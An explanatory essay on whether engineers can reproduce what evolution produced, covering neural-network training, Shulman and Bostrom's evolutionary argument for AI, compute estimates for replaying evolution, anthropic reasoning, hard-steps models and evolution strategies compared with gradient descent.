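# Can engineers reproduce the cognition that evolution produced? Design and emergence in machine learning

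## Specifying a system and training one

Machine learning is a way of building software in which engineers write a procedure that adjusts a program against examples. The program becomes able to do its task through these adjustments, without engineers specifying how. The large language models that answer questions and write code are built this way. The older approach is explicit design, in which a person specifies how each part of a system works before it runs.

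Human thought also came about without anybody specifying it. Natural selection produced brains over hundreds of millions of years without a plan, and many people have concluded that engineers, who do have plans, ought to be able to produce the same thing. This raises the question of whether they can, and whether a trained system counts as designed when the engineers who built it could not have written it down themselves. Someone who gets a thinking machine by running a vast automatic search may have done something closer to repeating evolution than to designing a mind.

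### Reading a digit, by rules and by training

Reading a handwritten digit is a small task that engineers can attempt either by specifying a system or by training one. Michael Nielsen works through it in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. In conventional programming, he writes in the introductory *What this book is about*, people break a big problem into many small, precisely defined tasks. So the programmer tries to define a 9 as a loop at the top with a vertical stroke at the bottom right. But some 9s have a loop that doesn't close, and others have a curled tail. Each variation needs a rule, and the new rules have exceptions too.

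A programmer can write a working rule based on how dark the image is. A 2 takes more ink than a 1, so the program can compare an image's darkness with the average for each digit and guess the closest match. It gets 22.25% of 10,000 test images right, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Nielsen says that other simple ideas reach 20 to 50%, and that a bit more work gets past 50%.

The darkness rule is deliberately simple, so its score is weak evidence of how far hand-written rules could go. Better evidence comes from people who built such systems professionally. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, judged it "almost impossible to build an accurate recognition system entirely by hand", because natural data vary too much. Most recognisers of the time combined a hand-written "feature extractor", which reduced each image to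 a few informative measurements, with a trainable part that sorted the measurements into classes. Most of the labour went into the feature extractor, which engineers had to redo for every new problem.

Nielsen's alternative is a neural network, which consists of simple units called neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and an adjustable offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. His network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, followed by a layer of 30 neurons and a final layer of 10, one per digit. It has 23,820 weights in total. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest output.

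The program starts them all at random, so the network's first answers are guesses. It then goes through 50,000 labelled images thirty times, adjusting the weights. After one pass, the network correctly classifies 9,129 of 10,000 test images, written by people whose handwriting was not in the training images. Its accuracy peaks at 95.42%, and a version with 100 neurons in the middle layer reaches 96.59% (both figures are the best of three runs). The program is 74 lines long and contains no description of what any digit looks like.

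People still chose the layers, the labelled examples and the measure of error. LeCun and colleagues held that no learning technique succeeds without some prior knowledge of the task, and they built theirs into the network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections. Each unit received input from only a small patch of the image, and they made units share weights to handle shifts and distortions in two-dimensional shapes. Researchers usually call such a built-in preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias. Banks used the resulting system to read millions of cheques.

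### How training moves a weight

Training needs a quantity to improve, which engineers call the objective. The obvious one, the number of digits the network gets right, works badly. A tiny change to one weight usually flips no image from wrong to right, so the count gives no hint about which way to move. Nielsen instead takes the squared distance between the ten outputs the network gave and the ten it should have given, averaged over the examples. That error changes smoothly as the weights change. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how steeply the error rises or falls with each weight and moves the weight a little way downhill:

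w_new = w − (step size) × (slope of the error)

A network with one weight, w, is enough to show how training works. The network has to convert yards to feet. Its output is w times the number of yards, and its only training example is that 2 yards equal 6 feet. The error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8(w − 3). Training starts with w at 0 and a step size of 0.1.

| Step | w before | Output for 2 yards | Error | Slope | w after |
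|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 | −0.96 | 2.976 |

After three training steps, the output for 2 yards is 5.952 feet, although nobody typed in the conversion factor of 3. Any programmer could have done so. Training is worthwhile when nobody knows which numbers to type, as with the digit reader's 23,820 weights.

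The engineer still chooses the step size, and a poor choice can make training fail. At 0.3 the first step overshoots to 7.2, the second swings back to −2.88, and the error grows each time. At 0.001 the first step reaches only 0.024. Nielsen saw both failures with digits. A step size of 0.001 left his 100-neuron version at about 21% accuracy after thirty passes, and a step size of 100 left the 30-neuron version at chance.

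In a real network, training applies the same rule to every weight at once, using each weight's own slope. The backpropagation algorithm calculates the slopes efficiently by working from the output back towards the input. To save time, programs usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples (ten, in Nielsen's runs). This variant is called stochastic gradient descent. In the main phase of training a language model, the objective is to predict the next word of a text accurately.

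Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can supply the right answer for each input. In most Go positions, for instance, nobody knows the correct move, but it is easy to tell who won once the game ends. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well it did. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent produces its own training data by acting, so the data it learns from depends on what it has already learned to do.

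### Selection without an experimenter

Natural selection also changes living things through many small steps, but it has no examples labeled with correct answers. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). Darwin's example was a wolf with unusually long legs, which runs faster, catches more prey and leaves more long-legged young.

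A made-up example shows how fast selection can work. Suppose one wolf in a hundred has long legs, long-legged wolves leave 10% more offspring, and offspring copy their parents exactly. (Real wolves don't, but ignoring sexual reproduction simplifies the arithmetic.) In the next generation, the long-legged share is 0.011 ÷ (0.011 + 0.99), or about 1.1%, too small a change to notice. The share passes one half after about 50 generations and reaches 99% after about 97. Repeated selection on one trait after another could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye. Darwin chose the eye as an example because it seemed that only design could explain it.

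The population's genes correspond roughly to the weights in the previous example, and reproduction takes the place of the scoring. Variants arise, and the ones that leave more descendants become common. This happens without a written objective or any calculation of a slope.

Philosophers have found cases that Lewontin's principles fit badly. A population can evolve when two variants leave equal numbers of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, and a population can meet all three conditions while selection holds it at a stable mixture. These cases are a problem for anyone who wants an exact definition, but they do not affect the explanation of the long-legged wolves.

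### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, suggested a way to combine selection and teaching in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so he looked for a quicker method.

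Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. Mutation is also random, whereas an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can think of a change that might fix it.

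Turing considered teaching the machine through rewards and punishments. Events shortly before a punishment should become less likely to recur, and events shortly before a reward more likely, which is close to how engineers now practise reinforcement learning. But he noted that a pupil taught only this way can take in no more information than the rewards and punishments carry. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times. Turing therefore also wanted a language in which the teacher could give orders. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

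The scheme has an inner loop, which educates one machine, and an outer loop, which searches for a machine that is easier to educate. Today, gradient descent runs the inner loop, while researchers mostly run the outer loop themselves by trying out architectures and learning algorithms.

### What "designed" can mean

A person can write a system's behaviour, as with the darkness rule, or write the learning algorithm and leave the behaviour to training, as Nielsen did in his 74 lines. A person can also write a search for learning algorithms, in which case no one writes either the behaviour or the rule by which the system learns it.

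Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, ran such a search in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Experts normally write the equations that determine how an agent changes in response to its rewards. The team replaced those equations with a second neural network, the meta-network, and gave it random weights, so the first update rule was random. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, then learned by that shared rule. The software used the agents' performance to calculate a gradient for the meta-network, adjusted the rule, and repeated the process.

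The team ran one search on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule also trained agents in kinds of environment that the search had not included. A second search, with more environments, produced a rule called Disco103. The team reports that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) accepts the achievement but notes that the search used only single-agent environments, and that how the rule performs alongside a teammate that is also learning was still an open question.

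*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) lists several ways to run the outer search, including gradient descent, evolution over neural networks, and prompting a language model to propose algorithms in code. In all of these a person still writes the outermost procedure, and the DeepMind team also chose the environments, but people plan less of the finished system in advance.

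### What "emergent" can mean

People who call an ability emergent may mean that nobody specified it, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody can explain it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that researchers apply the word to abilities that language models were not explicitly trained for, such as analogical and legal reasoning. Those abilities are emergent in the first sense, because the training objective was only to predict the next word.

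According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers most often call an ability emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is a standard example. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion adjustable parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from the scoring method.

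Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses the phrase "creation without understanding" because each neuron does simple arithmetic that anyone can follow, yet nobody can in practice derive the whole network's behavior from it. He admits that the phrase exaggerates, since people built these networks on purpose.

The digit reader's ability fits some of these meanings but not others. Its makers specified the task and had good reason to expect success, but Nielsen calls its performance "somewhat mysterious" because an automatic process found the weights. Havlík counts a network's ability to recognise cats as emergent because it belongs to the whole network and not to any single neuron, and the same reasoning applies to digits. That definition is so broad that it covers nearly everything a trained network does. "Unspecified" is the more useful sense for a comparison with evolution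 because it concerns how an ability came about. "Unpredicted" and "unexplained" describe what observers knew, which can change as they learn more.

Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter usage, taken from physics and the study of complex systems. For them, emergence requires a new and shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. The behaviour need not be surprising. They add that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because engineers design or train them to produce a target behaviour. They contrast these systems with quartz, which generates a voltage under pressure although no design, learning or selection aimed at that. This contrast groups training with design. A language model's arithmetic fits the division poorly, because people trained the model towards a target, but that target was predicting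 the next word rather than doing arithmetic.

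## The argument that engineers can match what evolution did

Turing hoped that an experimenter with ideas could reach a thinking machine faster than natural selection had reached the brain. Later writers used the comparison to argue that we should expect such machines. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a 1976 version of the argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote that several kinds of intelligence had already arisen under evolution's constraints, which "should give us great confidence" that people could soon do the same. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anybody built an aeroplane.

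In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Hardly anyone who accepts modern biology disputes the first premise, so the argument depends on the second, which covers both how hard it was for evolution to produce human intelligence and how engineers compare with evolution.

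### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate those claims. They also point out that the argument leaves the engineers' method open. Engineers might find a way of their own, or they might rerun evolution on a computer. For engineers who find their own way, Shulman and Bostrom write out an "argument from problem difficulty":

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
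3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.

"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and that most planets with life eventually evolve human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, which Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life evolves it.

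The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is about engineers rerunning evolution. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. Engineers would do this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and copies the better ones with random changes.

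Shulman and Bostrom take premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4, so both versions of the argument depend on the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The argument from problem difficulty also requires the inference that if selection could produce intelligence, engineers can too, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires very fast computers.

### From selection to engineering

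Nothing about evolution implies that engineers can do what selection did. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list the differences between the two. Selection has large populations and many generations, in which random mutation tries out improvements close to what already exists. Engineers have theory, planning and foresight, but less time and fewer resources. Some problems may therefore be solvable by only one of them.

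Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on how hard it is to produce a feature. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, producing the same feature should be a good deal easier for engineers, though he concedes that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem. But an engineer who can't reproduce a billion years of animal evolution has to find a shortcut, and evolution's success without one is no evidence that a shortcut exists.

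Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about AI researchers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. They also say that too much optimism makes the argument pointless, since clever enough engineers could solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind selection. The argument is therefore useful mainly to someone who already trusts engineers to do about as well as selection but is unsure how well selection did. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues separately that ordinary engineering will be enough. Some critics claim to have proved that no engineering could be enough.

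Support for the argument might come from other problems that both engineers and evolution have faced. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Moravec's example of flight also favours the engineers, at least on speed. But they solved a narrower problem, since an aeroplane doesn't find its own food, heal a torn wing or lay eggs as a bird does. Engineers haven't matched evolution on that wider problem, and Shulman and Bostrom mention in passing how difficult it would be to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

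Engineers have reproduced only part of vision by design. People designed the camera part by part, and it forms an image with a lens and a light-sensitive surface, much as an eye does. But LeCun and his colleagues thought it almost impossible to build a system by hand that recognises what is in an image, even for handwriting, and engineers achieved this by training. Success in chess is also partial. Programs outplay every human, but Shulman and Bostrom observe that the underlying algorithms don't transfer easily to other tasks. How well engineers have done depends a good deal on how much of the evolved ability they are expected to reproduce.

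All these cases are hand-picked, which makes them poor evidence about how often engineers succeed. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, describes a better method in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). It listed 32 candidate problems, including hovering, adhesion, liver function and storing energy, and planned to measure how long engineers took to match evolution's best design for each, how quickly they then surpassed it, and how similar the two designs were. The page describes work in progress and gives no results. For now, the argument that engineers can match what evolution did rests on a few encouraging examples in which people isolated one part of what an animal does and found their own way to do it. It is much less clear whether thinking can be isolated in the same way.

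### The cost of replaying evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires less ingenuity from engineers and more computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much more computing power, and they start by leaving out most of evolution. Engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They need to replay only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

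Scoring usually takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm, because the program has to let each brain develop, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than animals. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ neurons in total. They multiply by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest, which gives 10²⁵. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Before farming, humans accounted for less than a ten-millionth of the total, as there were fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each.

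To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run 10⁹ times faster than life did:

operations per second = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (operations per second to simulate one neuron)

An operation is one simple arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of operations needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. The table below shows the multiplication for each option that Shulman and Bostrom give. The totals in the last column use about 3 × 10⁷ seconds per year.

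| Neuron model | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the replay | Total operations in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1,200,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron in many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

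Shulman and Bostrom print a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end looks like a slip. Their least demanding model needs at least one operation per second for each neuron, and 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 is 10³⁴, a thousand times the printed figure.

Correcting it makes a replay even harder. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, did 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a machine capable of 10³¹ operations per second was about 100 years away, one capable of 10³⁴ about 120 years away, and one capable of 10⁴⁴ nearly 190 years away.

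Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, which forecasts AI progress by comparing the computation AI needs with quantities from biology. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her derivation. She assumed that our average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, which comes to 10⁴¹ operations over roughly a billion years, rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. The corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹, uses the same rate and period, and differs only because Cotra rounded the number of seconds. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both estimates depend on rough guesses about how many small animals there were and what their neurons did.

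*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects other forecasters' criticisms of Cotra's estimate, some of which would raise it and others lower it. Ege Erdil's best guess for an upper bound was 10⁴⁵ operations, based on the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. Jennifer Lin objected that the estimate leaves out the search over possible architectures, which would raise it by an unknown amount. Marius Hobbhahn thought the estimate was too high because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, and would cut the weight that forecasters give it to 3%.

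Shulman and Bostrom also expect engineers to need much less computation than evolution did. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, and a bigger brain uses more energy and slows growth, so selection often works against it. Much of selection goes into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid all this and give the candidates a series of steadily harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom don't know how much computation that would save; it could be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The total could also rise, because their figures include only brains, and the simulated animals would need bodies and a world to act in, though they think a simple artificial world would probably be enough.

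Actual training runs are nowhere near these totals. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the training of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which was the largest published estimate for any model. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Even a year of computing at the low end that Shulman and Bostrom printed would take about 600 billion times as many operations as training Grok 4. If training runs had grown a thousandfold since then, Cotra's figure would still be 200 billion times larger.

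People built current AI systems by choosing an architecture and training it by gradient descent, largely on text that other people had written. They didn't replay evolution, so the systems aren't evidence that a replay would work. The systems do support the step from selection to engineers in the argument from problem difficulty, because people used far less computation than evolution did to get some of the same abilities. The difference in computation doesn't measure how much more efficient engineers are than evolution, though, because evolution had already produced the brains of the people who wrote the text, and the two processes didn't produce the same thing.

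### What our own existence can show

Both versions of the argument still need premise 2, that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, the one planet we know well, supports this premise less than it seems to, because a planet where intelligence never evolved has no observers. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who looks into their own planet's past will find that intelligence evolved there. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

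Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. We can sensibly conclude from bats and dolphins that sonar isn't ridiculously hard to evolve, because people could have existed and wondered about it on a planet where no animal had it. We can't draw the same conclusion about intelligence from our own existence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

How much our existence shows depends on how one should reason from the fact that one exists, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the problem with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know the set-up, and you see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

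Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Here the group is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 1% of people are. So the room number favours heads:

chance of heads = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

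Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories in which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, as before, and the two effects cancel.

| | Chance of heads before seeing the room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
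|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Sampling plus Self-Indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The two approaches give very different answers when applied to evolution. If the reference class is "evolved intelligent beings", then under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because every member of the class evolved either way. The presence of sonar on Earth, however, is evidence of how easily sonar evolves. If you think it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have sonar, finding it on Earth makes the second theory a hundred times as likely as the first.

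The Self-Indication Assumption very strongly supports premise 2. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there would be under Hard Intelligence, so the assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by the same factor. Biological evidence of a trillion trillion to one against easy evolution would barely change the result. However, the assumption favours intelligence that usually takes billions of years to evolve and doesn't always appear, because if intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, few observers would arrive 4.5 billion years after their planet formed and see no aliens, as we do.

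Anyone who relies on the Self-Indication Assumption must also accept that giving any nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us requires becoming certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom say that such strong conclusions from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. I think a reader who shares that concern cannot derive premise 2 from the assumption and has to look at the evolutionary record instead.

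The same problem affects estimates of the computation needed to replay evolution. If Earth was the one success among N planets with life, then replaying its history once would probably fail, and engineers would need enough computation for many attempts. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion of Cotra's estimate, expresses doubt that the computation would rise in direct proportion to N, but points out that nobody knows N and that it could be arbitrarily large.

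### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence requires intelligence to have evolved only once, in our own line of descent. The selection effect therefore does little to weaken the evidence from animals that evolved intelligence separately from us, such as octopuses. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years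 ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

Shulman and Bostrom explain how this bears on premise 2. Intelligence could have been hard to evolve in many different ways, and the total chance that it was hard is the sum of their chances. One possibility was that complex learning, memory and tool use are almost impossible to evolve from a worm's nervous system. Several lineages evolved them separately, which makes that possibility much less likely and so lowers the total.

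The evolution of intelligence in several animal lineages doesn't rule out the possibility that human-level intelligence required rare luck. An octopus's cleverness may depend on a brain design that evolution could never extend to human level, just as a chess program cannot be extended into a scientist. The common ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that all its descendants needed. For example, eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Nervous systems, on Shulman and Bostrom's account, evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily improbable.

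Humans are the only living species to have crossed the gap between a crow's intelligence and a person's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to do so may prevent others from following, as humans have done by becoming the dominant tool-user and driving other species extinct. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, make a similar suggestion and add that nearly every ability that seems necessary for technology exists in some form in other animals. Human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, although researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. These explanations remove a reason to think this last step was hard, but they are not positive evidence that it was easy.

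### Hard steps

The timing of our arrival is evidence too. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had evolved about halfway through the period he thought Earth would stay habitable. Biology determines how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, while a planet's star determines how long the planet stays habitable, and he saw no reason for the two times to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have found ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where it does evolve, it has to do so while the planet is still habitable, and will probably do so late in that period.

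He attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps", necessary events that his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson explained how such steps behave using the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. If we hear only about the people who succeed, the three hardest locks all take roughly the same time in the cases we hear about, because anyone who spent ten hours on one of them failed. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock that takes a million years to pick on average would take about 0.2 to 0.3 hours in the successful cases.

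The time left over at the end is about as long as the gap between one hard step and the next, which limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through. The share of successful planets that finish at least that early is:

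(4/5)ⁿ

The share is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven, as Hanson calculated, and about 1% with twenty. Hundreds of hard steps can be ruled out. For the same reason, very probably no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

Having few hard steps helps the evolutionary argument. Shulman also notes in his slides that some of the likely hard steps, such as the origin of many-celled bodies, are irrelevant to people who already have computers. But a small number of steps doesn't limit how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the timing, and if it was the step from apes to people, it would matter most for AI.

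Mills and colleagues challenge the model's starting point. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These do look like hard steps, since each appears to have happened once and they are fairly evenly spaced, about 840 million years apart on average. But an event can also look unique because later versions died out without leaving fossils, or because the first species to make the step took all the available room. For instance, plant cells got their photosynthetic parts by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion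 years earlier, we would almost certainly not know about them.

Mills and colleagues also offer a reason for our late arrival that Carter had not considered. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. On this account, Earth has been fit for people for only the last 9% of its history, and we appeared late because oxygen took so long to build up. They claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model in which none of the steps was improbable, but they don't claim to have refuted the model.

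Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays and builds them into the model. If n hard steps must fit into a habitable period T, and the planet imposes delays that add up to D, then the last step happens on average at:

(n × T + D) ÷ (n + 1)

Watson takes T as about 5.7 billion years, with humans appearing after about 4.56 billion. Without delays, four hard steps fit exactly. With 1.5 billion years of delay, two steps give 4.3 billion and three give 4.65 billion, so the best fit lies between two and three. His preferred candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

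Oxygen levels cannot settle that last disagreement. Even on Mills and colleagues' dates, the air had enough oxygen for humans about 400 million years before humans appeared. Watson proposes testing the model as a whole by looking for oxygen on other planets. If there are no hard steps, many planets with life should have oxygen-rich atmospheres, which astronomers may be able to detect. Finding many of them would be strong evidence that photosynthesis evolves easily, but it would not show how hard it is for clever animals to evolve into people.

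## What natural selection, gradient descent and engineers each contribute

The case for engineers depends partly on how much faster a directed search is than a blind one. A programmer can measure the difference by training the same neural network with gradient descent and with random changes, then comparing the results. Turing expected an experimenter to beat natural selection by tracing a weakness to its cause. Backpropagation does something similar for every weight at once, whereas a mutation arises without any information about what is wrong.

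### A random step and the best step

A small change to a network's weights is a step in a space with one dimension for each weight. Gradient descent calculates the direction in which the score improves fastest. The cosine of the angle between a step and that direction is the fraction of the step's length that lies along it. The cosine is 1 for a step in that direction, 0 for a step at right angles to it, and negative for a step that makes the network worse.

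A space with d dimensions has d directions at right angles to one another, and the squares of a step's cosines with all of them add up to 1. A random step favours none of them, so each square is 1/d on average. With a million weights, the typical size of the cosine is:

1 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.001

Half of all short random steps make the network worse, and the other half typically improve it about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length.

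Combining many random steps works better. Suppose a program tries n random changes, multiplies each by how far its score was above or below the average, and takes the mean of the results. The parts that point the right way add up, while the rest mostly cancel. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate both parts for the simple case in which the slope is constant. On average, the combined step covers a distance α in the best direction, where α is the step size, and about α × √((d − 1)/n) at right angles to it. The cosine is therefore about:

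√(n ÷ (n + d))

| Random trials per step | Cosine with a million weights | Cosine with seven billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000012 |
| 30 | 0.0055 | 0.000065 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 0.012 |

Gradient descent finds the best direction for its batch of examples in one forward and one backward pass through the network. That direction is only approximately right for the whole task, since another batch would give a different one. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) compared the gradients from pairs of random batches of 50 handwritten digits and found an average correlation of 39%.

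They also measured how well random trials estimate the gradient. Their digit-recognition network had 3,274,634 weights, and they ran 10,000 random trials for each step. The formula predicts a cosine of 0.055 under ideal conditions, and they measured a correlation of 3.9%. After 2,000 steps, the network classified 96.99% of test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for the same network trained for as many steps by gradient descent. A very inaccurate direction was good enough to learn the task almost as well, and the main drawback was the number of trials each step needed.

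### Evolution strategies and mutation

Zhang and colleagues were testing an evolution strategy, one of a family of search methods loosely based on natural selection. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that learns from every offspring, including the bad ones. The program makes n copies of the network and adds random noise to the weights of each. It scores every copy and estimates the slope of the score:

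estimated slope = (1 ÷ nσ) × (score₁ × ε₁ + … + scoreₙ × εₙ)

Here ε₁ is the first copy's random change before scaling, and σ sets how large the changes are. The program then moves the original network a little way up the estimated slope, throws the copies away and starts again.

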